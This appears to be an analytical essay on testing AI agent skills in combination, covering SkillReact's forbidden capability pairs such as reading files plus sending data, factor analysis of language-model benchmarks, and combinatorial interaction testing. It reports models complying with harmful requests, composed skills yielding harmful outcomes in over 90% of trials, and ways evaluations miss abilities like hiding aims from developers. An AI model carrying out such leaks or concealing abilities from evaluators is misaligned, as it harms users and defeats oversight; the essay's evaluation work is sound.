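Wang and colleagues chose their labels with security in mind. Their framework, SkillReact, records which of eight capabilities each skill has: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network, accepting incoming connections, reading environment variables (settings that often include passwords), starting other programs, accessing credentials, and reading information about the system. It also defines ten forbidden patterns, which are combinations of capabilities that should not occur together.

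Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately can reach it together if it requires something from both. Such joint requirements appeared in 42.6% of the multi-tool task records that Spera examined. SkillReact is an attempt to count unsafe pairs.

Of the 1,520 skills that Wang and colleagues downloaded from the registry ClawHub, 869 individually matched a forbidden pattern. The other 651 passed this check and formed the 211,575 pairs. All 1,520 skills would form about 1.15 million pairs, and in 82% of these at least one skill failed the check. The number of pairs left depends heavily on how strict the check is. If it had flagged 36% of skills, the rate in an earlier security study that Wang and colleagues cite, 973 skills would have passed and formed 472,878 pairs.

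For each remaining pair, the program combined the two skills' capabilities and checked them for a forbidden pattern. The result depends only on the two lists of capabilities, so many of the 211,575 checks are repeats.

Seven of the ten patterns consist of two capabilities. Four combine sending data over a network with reading files, accessing credentials, reading environment variables or reading system information. The other three combine starting programs with reading environment variables, accepting connections or writing files. The last three of the ten patterns have three capabilities each, but each contains one of the seven pairs, so they never flag anything the pairs miss. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by removing them.

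Eight capabilities can be present or absent in 2^8, or 256, ways. The number of these profiles that avoid every pattern depends mainly on two capabilities, sending data and starting programs:

- With neither of them, a skill can have any of the other six, which gives 64 profiles.
- A skill that sends data but doesn't start programs can add only file writing and incoming connections, for 4 profiles.
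- A skill that starts programs but doesn't send data can add file reading, credentials and system information, for 8 profiles.
- A skill with both can have nothing else, which leaves 1 profile.

Each of the 651 skills has one of these 77 profiles, so two skills can form at most 3,003 pairs of profiles: 2,926 in which the profiles differ and 77 in which they are the same. Of these pairs, 792 break the policy. Each pair of profiles covers an average of at least 70 pairs of skills, which all get the same verdict.

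The eight capabilities form 28 pairs, seven of which are forbidden. Anyone who knows those seven and the profile of each skill can work out the verdict for all 211,575 pairs of skills.

### Why sets of three add nothing here

A user can install many skills at once, but the program does not need to check larger sets if it has checked the pairs. Checking every larger set would be impractical, since the 651 skills form 45.8 million sets of three, 7.4 billion sets of four and about 10^196 sets of any size.

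Every forbidden set of skills, whatever its size, contains a forbidden skill or a forbidden pair. A set of 20 skills, for example, breaks the policy only if the skills together have both capabilities in at least one of the seven two-capability patterns. If a single skill has both, the check of single skills has already flagged it. Otherwise, one skill has the first capability and another has the second, and those two skills form a forbidden pair.

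The interaction order of these hazards is two, meaning that two is the smallest number of factors that must occur together to produce one. Many software failures also need only a few factors, but here the number is low because of how the researchers wrote their policy. If they had kept only the three longer patterns, 192 profiles would have passed instead of 77, and checking pairs would no longer have caught every hazard. For example, one skill might access credentials, another read files and a third send data. Each pair would pass, but all three together would match a pattern.

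At least one real hazard may require three elements. One of the longer patterns comes from Willison's "lethal trifecta", which combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Wang and colleagues left out untrusted content because it depends on what the agent encounters, not on a skill's fixed capabilities. If a policy required all three elements, and three skills supplied one each, a tester would have to consider sets of three. Sets of four would still be unnecessary, since no pattern would need a fourth element.

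### The price of so short a description

The program flagged 47,075 of the 211,575 pairs, or 22.25%. By far the most common match, with 33,708 pairs, was a skill that reads files paired with one that sends data. No single skill in the pool has both capabilities, so 33,708 must be the number of file readers multiplied by the number of skills that send data. The published counts for the patterns are consistent with only one solution, 159 file readers and 212 skills that send data, so 371 skills account for all 33,708 flags.

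At these rates, about 92% of random sets of ten skills would contain both a file reader and a skill that sends data. In the original argument, by contrast, a few dangerous combinations are hidden among a vast number of harmless ones. SkillReact can check every combination, but it would warn almost everyone who installs ten skills.

Most of these warnings seem to be wrong. Wang and colleagues drew 20 flagged examples of each pattern, had two language models assess them, and then had a person review all 200. The reviewer upheld 39. After weighting for how common each pattern is, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of flags point to a real risk, with a plausible range of 11% to 27%. For the pattern that combines reading files with sending data, the reviewer upheld only two of 20. A pair can match several patterns, so the share of risky pairs is harder to estimate, but they put it at around 4%.

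Even those figures may be less certain than they look. The reviewer could see both models' verdicts and never overruled them in the 159 cases where the models agreed with each other. That might be because the models were right or because their verdicts swayed the reviewer. The review also covered only flagged pairs, so it cannot show how many of the other 164,500 pairs are dangerous in ways that the eight capabilities don't capture.

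The capability labels are another source of error. The program assigns them by searching each skill's text and code for patterns, so a skill can get a label for a capability that its instructions only mention. About a quarter of the passages that triggered the label for starting programs were close to a negating word such as "not". When a language model independently labelled 50 of the skills, its agreement with the program averaged 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most common match combines sending data with reading files. Agreement was 0.50 for sending data but only 0.03 for reading files.

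A finer description would help only if somebody could apply it accurately. If each of the eight capabilities had two variants, such as reading private files and reading public ones, the number of possible profiles would rise from 256 to 65,536, but the number of capability pairs only from 28 to 120. As long as all hazards involved two capabilities, a person could still review the pairs in an afternoon, but labelling tens of thousands of skills correctly would be much harder.

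It also matters whether an agent uses the capabilities it has. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, in 12 with an unrelated pair and in 11 with a pair that matched a forbidden pattern. In this experiment, the danger came from the request and the model's willingness to follow it. The trials without skills revealed that danger, and testing more pairs of skills would not have.

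### Sets and ordered sequences

SkillReact treats capabilities as a set, so reading a file and then sending data counts the same as sending data and then reading a file. Only the first order could leak the file. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a skill's capability space as every ordered arrangement of one or more of its capabilities, without repeats.

Eight capabilities form 256 sets, including the empty one. If order matters and no capability repeats, they form 109,601 lists, about 428 times as many. These are the empty list, 8 lists of one capability, 56 of two, 336 of three, and so on up to 40,320 of all eight.

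Counting order also makes the increase from combining skills look larger. If two skills have three capabilities each and none in common, each skill has seven non-empty sets of capabilities, and together they have 63, of which 49 are new. If order counts, each skill has 15 arrangements and together they have 1,956, of which 1,926 are new. Zhou and colleagues prove that if both skills are safe alone, any unsafe behaviour of the combination must be among the new arrangements. Their result doesn't determine how many of these are unsafe.

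Order can matter. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports tests in which one skill finds something and a second skill acts on it. The harmful outcome never occurred when agents had only the first skill, and occurred in an average of 1.4% of trials when they had only the second. When the first skill's output fed into the second, the rate was above 90% for DeepSeek-V4 and lower for other models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The combination mattered more here than in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, probably because the first skill supplied a target for the second to use. In their experiment, the request already spelled out the harmful act.

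Even if order matters, a tester doesn't need to run 109,601 tests, one for each ordered list of capabilities. Under SkillReact's policy, 2,019 of these lists avoid all seven forbidden pairs and 107,582 contain at least one, and checking the 28 possible pairs is enough to classify every list. If a pair's danger depended on its order, there would be 56 pairs to check. The number of tests would become unmanageable only if hazards depended on the exact order of many capabilities, or on details that the eight labels leave out, such as which file an agent reads and where it sends the contents.

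## Factor analysis of test scores, which finds few abilities

SkillReact's eight capability labels came from its designers' judgment about what makes an agent dangerous. Psychologists can instead derive a short list of abilities from test results, using factor analysis. They look at which tests the same people tend to do well on, and explain the pattern with a small number of underlying abilities, called factors. Since 2023, researchers have applied this method to language models, with models in place of people, and have found between one and eight factors. If so few abilities determined how well a model does on every task, a tester could skip most of the combinations in the original argument.

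### One ability or 120

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single general ability contributes to performance in every subject.

Suppose many models take tests in algebra, physics and history. Their scores correlate at 0.72 for algebra and physics, 0.63 for algebra and history, and 0.56 for physics and history, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A single factor can produce all three correlations if it correlates at 0.9 with algebra, 0.8 with physics and 0.7 with history. Multiplying any two of these numbers, called loadings, gives the correlation between the two tests (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for example). Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, which here is 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average. The rest is specific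 to each test or due to chance.

With more tests, one factor is often not enough. The general formula is

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's test scores, f is a shorter list of its abilities, L is the table of loadings and e is what the abilities leave unexplained.

The formula allows different choices of abilities for f. If a model scores 3 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge, we could instead give it 4 for "reasoning plus knowledge" and 2 for "reasoning minus knowledge". Both descriptions contain the same information and predict the same test scores. Switching between such descriptions is called rotation, and researchers usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret.

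The American psychologist J. P. Guilford used this freedom to support a much longer list. In his theory, each ability applies one of five operations (such as memory) to one of four kinds of content (such as symbols) and yields one of six products (such as classes), which makes 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 abilities. Spearman's single ability forms no combinations, whereas Guilford's 120 form 8,214,570 sets of four. Guilford later split one kind of content into visual and auditory, which raised the total to 150 abilities and 20,260,275 sets of four.

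To test the theory, Guilford specified in advance which tests should load on which factors, then rotated the factors to match that pattern as closely as possible. In 1973, John Horn and John Knapp applied the same kind of procedure to randomly generated theories and found comparable support for them. Guilford's method could therefore have supported almost any list of abilities, so the support it found was little evidence for his 120 abilities.

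Many psychologists now use a model with about 16 broad abilities below a general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) states that the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's test scores. Sixteen abilities can be combined into 1,820 sets of four.

### Between one and eight factors in language models

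Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these explained 82% of the variation in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting the next word, which is a good reason to treat those two as separate abilities. But 29 models are very few for estimating 81 loadings (how strongly each task is related to each factor). The three factors also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common measure of fit for which the conventional minimum is 0.90.

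The factors also didn't always match the labels given by Burnell, a cognitive scientist who had classified the tasks by the main ability each seemed to need. Two deductive reasoning tasks loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor, while a test of social bias had one of the highest loadings.

Ilić and Gignac used 12 tests and a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models, many of them near-duplicates, and reduced these to 591. They had chosen the tests to represent four human abilities but could not get an acceptable fit with those four, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). They found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation, and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Keeping more of the near-duplicates, for a total of 1,599 or 2,415 models, made little difference.

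*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses four dimensions to describe the scores of 285 models on 12 benchmarks, because adding more improved the fit very little. The researchers show that other sets of four dimensions would fit the data exactly as well. To choose among them, they picked four benchmarks and assumed that each measures only one ability: mathematics, following instructions, common sense or logical reasoning. The data therefore support using four dimensions for these 12 benchmarks, but the dimensions' names follow from which four benchmarks the researchers picked and what they assumed each one measures.

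*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) has the longest list, with eight factors found in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Tests count as measuring the same ability here if the same models do well on them, even if the tests look different. A maths test and a test of summarizing stories both load on "precision and fidelity", while two tests of whether one statement follows from another load on different factors. With six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra ones were redundant. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number. At least one of the eight is weak. "Social and ethical judgment" has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most about 14% of the variation in scores on any test.

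In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) needed only one factor to describe the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the variation, and its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Kearns analysed the largest sample, 4,395 models tested on 19 groups of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, and used five factors. The table compares the number of pairs of tests with the number of pairs of factors in each study.

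| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Pairs of tests | Pairs of factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 351 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | 66 | 1 |
| Cai and colleagues | 285 | 12 | 4 | 66 | 6 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | 946 | 28 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 45 | 0 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 171 | 10 |

The choice of tests probably explains some of the differences. Haznitrama and colleagues used mostly difficult tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, while Maimon and colleagues also included tests of sentiment classification, summarization and social bias.

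How the scores are analyzed also affects whether one factor dominates. In Kearns's standard analysis, one of the five factors accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns suspected that dominant factors like this one, including the general factor of Ilić and Gignac, mostly reflect model size. A revised analysis allowed for an effect of model size on every ability. It also related ability to test scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because scores level off near 100% and near the score expected from guessing. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

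Kearns credits this to separating size from ability, but it seems to come from the curve. A version with the curve but without the adjustment for size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). Size also explains only part of the similarity between tests. When Kearns removed its effect, the average correlation between groups of puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

### Predicting a result without running the test

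If eight abilities explain nearly all the differences between models, a tester could measure those eight and infer how a model would perform on everything else. Compositional redundancy would then be very high, and it would hardly matter whether the list of skills had 100 entries or 10,000. Burnell and colleagues make a milder recommendation, that benchmarks focus on tasks that represent each broad ability.

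Maimon and colleagues tested the shortcut on 20 models that they had left out of the factor analysis. They ran 12 of their 44 tasks on each model, estimated its eight abilities from the results, and used those estimates to calculate its scores on all 44. The calculated scores were close to the real ones for all but one model.

They could also predict results on a new task. They left one task out of the analysis, used 12 models' scores on it to estimate its loadings, and then used those loadings to predict the other 48 models' scores. For tasks that resembled others in the collection, the predicted and actual scores correlated at more than 0.85 on average. Predictions were worse for tasks that resembled few others, such as a set of short reasoning puzzles called bAbI.

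But such a prediction requires the model's abilities and the task's loadings. A dozen tests can supply the abilities, but the loadings come from running other models on the same task, so the method can't predict results on a combination no model has been tested on. The list of 100 skills has 3,921,225 combinations of four, and running 12 older models on each would take about 47 million runs. A tester could avoid this by predicting a combination's loadings from those of its component skills, but none of these studies tried that.

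Another approach is to rate the tasks directly. ADeLe, a system that José Hernández-Orallo (one of Burnell's co-authors) and others introduced in 2025, uses a language model to rate what each test question demands on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs. Testers can then predict how a model will do on a new question by comparing the question's ratings with the model's record on other questions, without running a dozen other models first. The 18 scales form only 153 pairs, but there would be 262,144 possible profiles even if each demand were simply present or absent. Rating each demand separately may also miss failures that occur only when skills are combined, like those in *AgentCoMa*.

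The hardest case for safety testing is a new model that is stronger than its predecessors. Kearns's experiment came close to this. Kearns left out one group of puzzles, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and then used the results of the weakest 80% of models on the missing group to predict those of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. A simpler method, from Ruan and colleagues in 2024, had an error of 1.47, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Ruan and colleagues had earlier used results from weaker models to predict some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in stronger ones.

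Kearns's predictions were much worse for some tasks than for others. The error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins but 5.88 for working out when somebody was free during the day. A tester who relied on the average error would not know in advance whether the prediction for an untested task was close or far off.

When Maimon and colleagues derived the factors from 48 older models and applied them to up to 12 newer ones, the prediction error was three to four times as large as for the older models. They interpret this as improvement within the same eight abilities, but a new ability would also increase the error. The largest errors were for models from a single family, which suggests that some developers' training methods fit the old pattern less well than others.

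### How a thousand skills can produce one factor

A general factor doesn't prove that there are few skills. Arguing against Spearman in 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many unrelated abilities can produce the same correlations between test scores as a single general ability, if each test draws on many of them.

Factor analysis can find one large factor even when the underlying skills are separate. Suppose models have 1,000 skills, and being good at one doesn't predict being good at another. Each test draws on a random 600 of them. Any two tests then share about 360 skills, so their scores correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6. Factor analysis would find one factor that explains about 60% of the variation in every test, close to the 65.6% that Ilić and Gignac report.

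In this example, the general factor would be almost useless for predicting performance on a single task. A task whose score is the sum of just four of the 1,000 skills would correlate at about 0.06 with a model's total across all of them, so the total would explain about 0.4% of the variation in that task's scores, compared with 60% for the broad tests.

Real models are more predictable than this, partly because size and training improve many skills together. But SkillEval ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 72% of the time, so results on single problems are much less certain than you might expect from the correlations between whole benchmarks.

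Averaging explains some of this difference. Most of the puzzle groups that Kearns used contain 250 questions. If a model always failed on one combination of skills, and that combination appeared in two of the questions, the model's score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. Factor analysis uses the average score and would treat such a small drop as noise.

The formula also adds abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a task might require reading a chart and doing a calculation with its numbers. One model scores 5 for both chart reading and arithmetic, and another scores 1 for chart reading and 9 for arithmetic. If both abilities have the same loading, the formula predicts the same result for both models, although the second may be unable to start the calculation because it can't read the chart. The S-shaped curve that Cai and colleagues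 use doesn't solve this, because they add up the abilities before applying the curve.

Factors describe how models differ from one another, not the skills that a task requires. If every model that is good at reading charts is also good at arithmetic, the two skills will appear as one factor, even though each task needs both. A developer could separate them by training a model on arithmetic alone.

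### Abilities that leave no trace in the scores

The number of tests limits the number of factors. Ten benchmarks can't yield more than ten factors, and the usual method can't reliably identify more than six, because a six-factor model already has as many adjustable numbers as there are correlations between ten tests (45). Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor in their ten benchmarks, but they could have found at most about six. No analysis of those benchmarks could have found 120 abilities.

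An ability that all models share equally doesn't show up as a factor either, because it causes no differences in their scores. If all 156 models could write convincing fraudulent emails equally well, the analysis would find no factor for fraud, and a tester who looked only at the factors would have no reason to check for it.

An ability that only one model has is almost as hard to detect. Suppose that general ability follows a bell curve across the 156 models, and that only the strongest model can carry out a certain attack. General ability then determines which model is dangerous, but a test of the attack would correlate with general ability at only about 0.2, because the other 155 models all score zero. In a factor analysis, the test would seem only weakly related to general ability. A dangerous ability would produce this pattern when it first appears in a new model.

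Finally, the benchmarks may omit an ability entirely. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a visual puzzle test in which they had to work out the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. The models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks, though ten models are too few for a precise estimate and the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7. GPT-5 solved 28% of the puzzles and Qwen3-VL, a model with freely available weights, solved 49%, while people average 81%. But the combined score on this and two other psychological tests, in text and image versions, correlated strongly (0.86) with the benchmark average.

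Safety-related tests may also be harder than most to predict from the others. Maimon and colleagues ranked their 44 tasks by how much new information each adds. Tests of film-review sentiment and everyday common sense were among the most redundant. TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was among the most informative, along with a grammar test and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. None of the 44 tasks measures whether a model can break into a network or hide its aims from its developers, so the eight factors can't show whether those abilities follow the same pattern.

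## Interaction testing, where one test covers many combinations

Factor analysis can predict a model's score on a task it hasn't tried only after other models have tried that task. Software testers also face more combinations than they can run, so they make each test cover many at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) describes a control system with 20 sensors, each with ten possible readings. There are 10^20 combinations of readings, but each test sets all 20 sensors, so it covers 190 pairs of readings and 4,845 sets of four. Testers can cover every possible pair with 180 well-chosen tests.

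A factor is anything testers can vary, and a setting is a value it can take. A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which, for any t factors, every combination of their settings appears at least once.

### Ten tests for 72 configurations

A longer guide from the US standards agency NIST, also titled *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), describes an application that has to run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases, which makes 72 configurations. The following array has strength two, so its ten tests cover every pair of settings.

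| Test | Operating system | Browser | Protocol | Processor | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows XP | Explorer | IPv4 | Intel | MySQL |
| 2 | Windows XP | Firefox | IPv6 | AMD | Sybase |
| 3 | Windows XP | Explorer | IPv6 | Intel | Oracle |
| 4 | OS X | Firefox | IPv4 | AMD | MySQL |
| 5 | OS X | Explorer | IPv4 | Intel | Sybase |
| 6 | OS X | Firefox | IPv4 | Intel | Oracle |
| 7 | Red Hat | Explorer | IPv6 | AMD | MySQL |
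| 8 | Red Hat | Firefox | IPv4 | Intel | Sybase |
| 9 | Red Hat | Firefox | IPv4 | AMD | Oracle |
| 10 | OS X | Firefox | IPv6 | AMD | Oracle |

There are 57 pairs of settings, and each test covers ten of them. An array that covers every pair needs at least nine tests, because the three operating systems and three databases alone form nine pairs, and each test can cover only one of those.

For n factors with v settings each, the number of tests needed to cover every set of t settings is roughly proportional to v^t × log n, so it grows slowly with the number of factors. With five settings per factor, Kuhn and colleagues needed 3,019 tests to cover all sets of four settings for 20 factors, and 3,749 for 30 factors. The number of sets rose from 3.0 million to 17.1 million, but the number of tests rose only 24%, because each test covers more sets when there are more factors. The number of tests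 grows much faster with the strength, t. For 20 factors, covering all sets of three settings took only 444 tests.

### The same idea with 101 skills

A software test gives every factor a setting, but a task uses only a few of a model's skills. To cover all pairs of the 101 skills in Skill-Mix with tests that use six skills each, a tester must choose sets of six so that every two skills appear together in at least one set. Each test covers 15 pairs, so covering all 5,050 pairs takes at least 337 tests. The table shows the same calculation for larger sets.

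| Skills in a set | Sets from 101 skills | Covered by one six-skill test | Lower bound on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 15 | 337 |
| 3 | 166,650 | 20 | 8,333 |
| 4 | 4,082,925 | 15 | 272,195 |
| 5 | 79,208,745 | 6 | 13,201,458 |

A real suite would need more tests than this, because some sets would inevitably appear twice. Choosing tests at random is much less efficient. A tester would need about 2,900 random six-skill tests to expect only one pair to be missing. The 100 random draws that Yu and colleagues used would cover about a quarter of the pairs.

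Covering all pairs looks feasible, but covering all sets of four does not. At 81 hours of human work per test, 337 tests would take about 14 working years and 272,195 would take about 11,000. The number of tests also no longer grows at a slow, logarithmic rate as skills are added. Doubling the list to 202 skills would quadruple the bound for pairs, to 1,354, because each test would still use only six skills. Longer tasks that each used 20 skills would lower the bounds to 27 tests for pairs and 843 for sets of four.

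The definition of a skill affects the number of tests less than it affects the number of combinations. Splitting every skill into two components that a task always needs together multiplied C(N,k) by 14 million in the example with 100 skills, but it leaves the number of tests for pairs unchanged. Any test that includes two skills also includes all their components, so the original suite already covers every pair of components. Splitting every skill into ten variants increases the number of tests needed, since each pair of skills becomes 100 pairs of variants, and the bound rises from 337 to 33,667.

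### What a failed six-skill test hides

If a model passes a six-skill test, it has used all 15 pairs successfully, at least in that text. If it fails, there are 63 possible causes, counting each single skill, each pair, and each larger set.

Software testers can often narrow this down by comparing tests. Suppose a single pair is responsible for the failures in the array above. If only tests 2 and 8 fail, the pair must be Firefox with Sybase, the only one that occurs in both. If only test 2 fails, it could be any of the five pairs that occur in no other test.

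This works well when failures are rare, but GPT-4 earned full marks on only 29% of six-skill sets. At that rate it would pass about 98 of 337 tests, which would confirm at most 1,470 of the 5,050 pairs. The other tests would leave most of their pairs unresolved, even though GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of pairs when asked for only two skills. Skill-Mix also gives a point for each skill, so the tester would know which skill was missing from a text, but not which other skill had interfered with it.

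Failing a test that combines several skills can be falsely reassuring when the test is for dangerous abilities. For example, a model might convincingly write an urgent email and pose as an authority, but fail a six-skill test because it left out a metaphor that a criminal would not ask for. Testing each pair of skills separately would avoid this problem, but it would take 5,050 tests, about 15 times as many as testing six skills at a time.

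### How many factors have software failures involved?

Covering pairs or sets of four factors is enough if no failure depends on more factors than that. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) looked for evidence of this by reading 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and comparing them with earlier studies of medical device recalls, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. For each failure, they counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger it. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

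The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues adds network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The table gives the percentage of failures that took no more than the stated number of factors to trigger.

| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
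| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The most factors that had to combine to cause a failure was six, in the browser and the web server. Pairwise tests would have missed 3% to 47% of the failures, depending on the system. The guide also covers 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. Of these, 93% needed only one factor to trigger them, and none needed more than three.

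Later data fit the same pattern. A tutorial from the Austrian research centre SBA Research (2019) adds several data sets, including two for the MySQL database, and still reports no failure that involved more than six factors. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the evidence consists of thousands of failure reports. Covering more combinations also seems to help in practice. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

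These records could still understate how complicated failures get. Someone had to notice and diagnose each failure before its factors could be counted, and a failure that needs ten conditions may never recur often enough for that. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to use. The browser and server counts also err in the other direction, because Kuhn and colleagues assumed the higher number when a report was unclear. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all sets of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but adds that such testing cannot guarantee finding every defect.

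The numbers may be low because of how people write programs. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 points in aircraft software where the program chooses what to do next. About 74% of these choices depended on one variable and 94% on one or two, though one choice depended on 19. A language model's output depends on billions of parameters at once rather than on hand-written conditions, so this explanation gives little reason to expect that its failures will also involve six factors or fewer.

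Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that faults in learned systems are not always reproducible, so trying each combination once may not be enough. If a model leaks a password in one out of ten attempts at a task, a single run will probably miss it.

### The choice of factors changes the guarantee

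With ordinary software, the factors are often obvious because each one is an input field or a configuration option, but with an AI model the tester has to choose them. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about photographs, shows how much depends on this choice.

They damaged photographs in five ways, such as blurring, at four strengths, and did the same to the questions with typing errors and similar changes. Each question therefore had 20 damaged images and 20 damaged wordings, which made 400 combinations. Four models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, produced about 2.6 million answers to 1,500 questions in their original and damaged forms. In one case, a model still answered correctly with either a slight blur or a few confused characters, but the two together changed its answer from "black" to "brown".

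A tester could treat the damaged image as one factor and the damaged wording as another. Each factor would have 20 settings, and covering every pair of settings would take all 400 combinations. The tester could instead use four factors: the kind of image damage, its strength, the kind of wording damage, and its strength. Then 25 of the same 400 combinations would be enough to cover every pair, and both suites would have 100% pairwise coverage.

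Wan and Wang looked at questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and with each kind of damage alone. The two Qwen models failed 26% and 29% of these questions in at least one of the 400 combinations. The full suite finds all of these failed questions by definition, while suites of 25 tests built from the four factors found 53% of them for one model and 57% for the other.

That was better than 25 random tests, which would find about 43%, but worse than starting with the heaviest damage, which found 65% and 68%. The methods that used records of past failures found the most. Starting with the combinations on which other models had failed most often found about 80% for both models, and using the same model's failures on other photographs found about 81%. If this also holds for combinations of skills, a tester could gain more from a record of past failures than from covering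 a list evenly.

The choice of factors also determines the interaction order. The "black" to "brown" error involves two factors on the shorter list but may involve four on the longer one (blur, its strength, confused characters, and their strength). The finding that software failures involve at most six factors has the same uncertainty, because someone had to decide what counted as one condition.

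A tester can also leave out the factor that matters. Cody and colleagues trained a network to recognize upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, and a measure of how poorly the test images covered the pairs of factor values found in the training images rose from 0 to 0.28. Coverage was related to error only when the list of factors included one that changed with rotation. When the list included only the digit, its density and whether it had a closed loop, coverage was unrelated to error.

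### Do results on small sets predict results on larger ones?

A tester who covers all pairs of skills still has to guess how the model will do with four or five. GPT-4's steep drop on larger sets of skills suggests that this guess is risky. In STaD, one model even scored higher than another on single skills but lower on full problems.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write 13,957 short texts that each showed one, two or three of the Skill-Mix skills, and used them to train two small models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The texts with two or three skills used only the 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, including logic and theory of mind, appeared only in single-skill texts. The researchers then tested the models on sets of up to five skills.

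Both models improved on larger sets of skills than they had seen in training. On sets of four held-out skills, LLaMA's success rate rose from 1% to 9% and Mistral's from 1% to 26%. On sets of five, LLaMA's rose from 0% to 2% and Mistral's from 1% to 13%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to combine skills, since this training included no combinations of the held-out skills. Despite the gains, both models still failed most of the time. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

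The table shows LLaMA's success rate on the 53 literary and rhetorical skills after different kinds of training.

| Training texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| One skill each | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two skills each | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills each | 89% | 51% | 24% | 8% | 3% |

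The second and third versions of the model are almost equally good at single skills, but one succeeds on 15% of pairs and the other on 50%. The last two versions are almost equally good at pairs, but one succeeds on 12% of sets of three and the other on 24%. Scores on smaller sets of skills therefore predict scores on larger sets poorly, unless the tester also knows how the model was trained.

The results also show that further training can make a reassuring test result outdated. Before this training, LLaMA could combine three held-out skills only 4% of the time. Training on fewer than 14,000 examples raised that to 37%, and anyone who can train a released model could make a similar change after testing ends.

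### When a few training tasks are enough for thousands

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, prove that learning to combine can, under some conditions, require very few examples. In their theory, a task has T steps, and each step uses one of D possible operations, so there are D^T tasks. With ten operations and four steps, there are 10,000. The theorem says that a suitable learner needs to train on only about

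D × ln(100DT)

randomly chosen tasks, which is 83 in this example. It can then identify all the steps of a new task with a probability of at least 98%.

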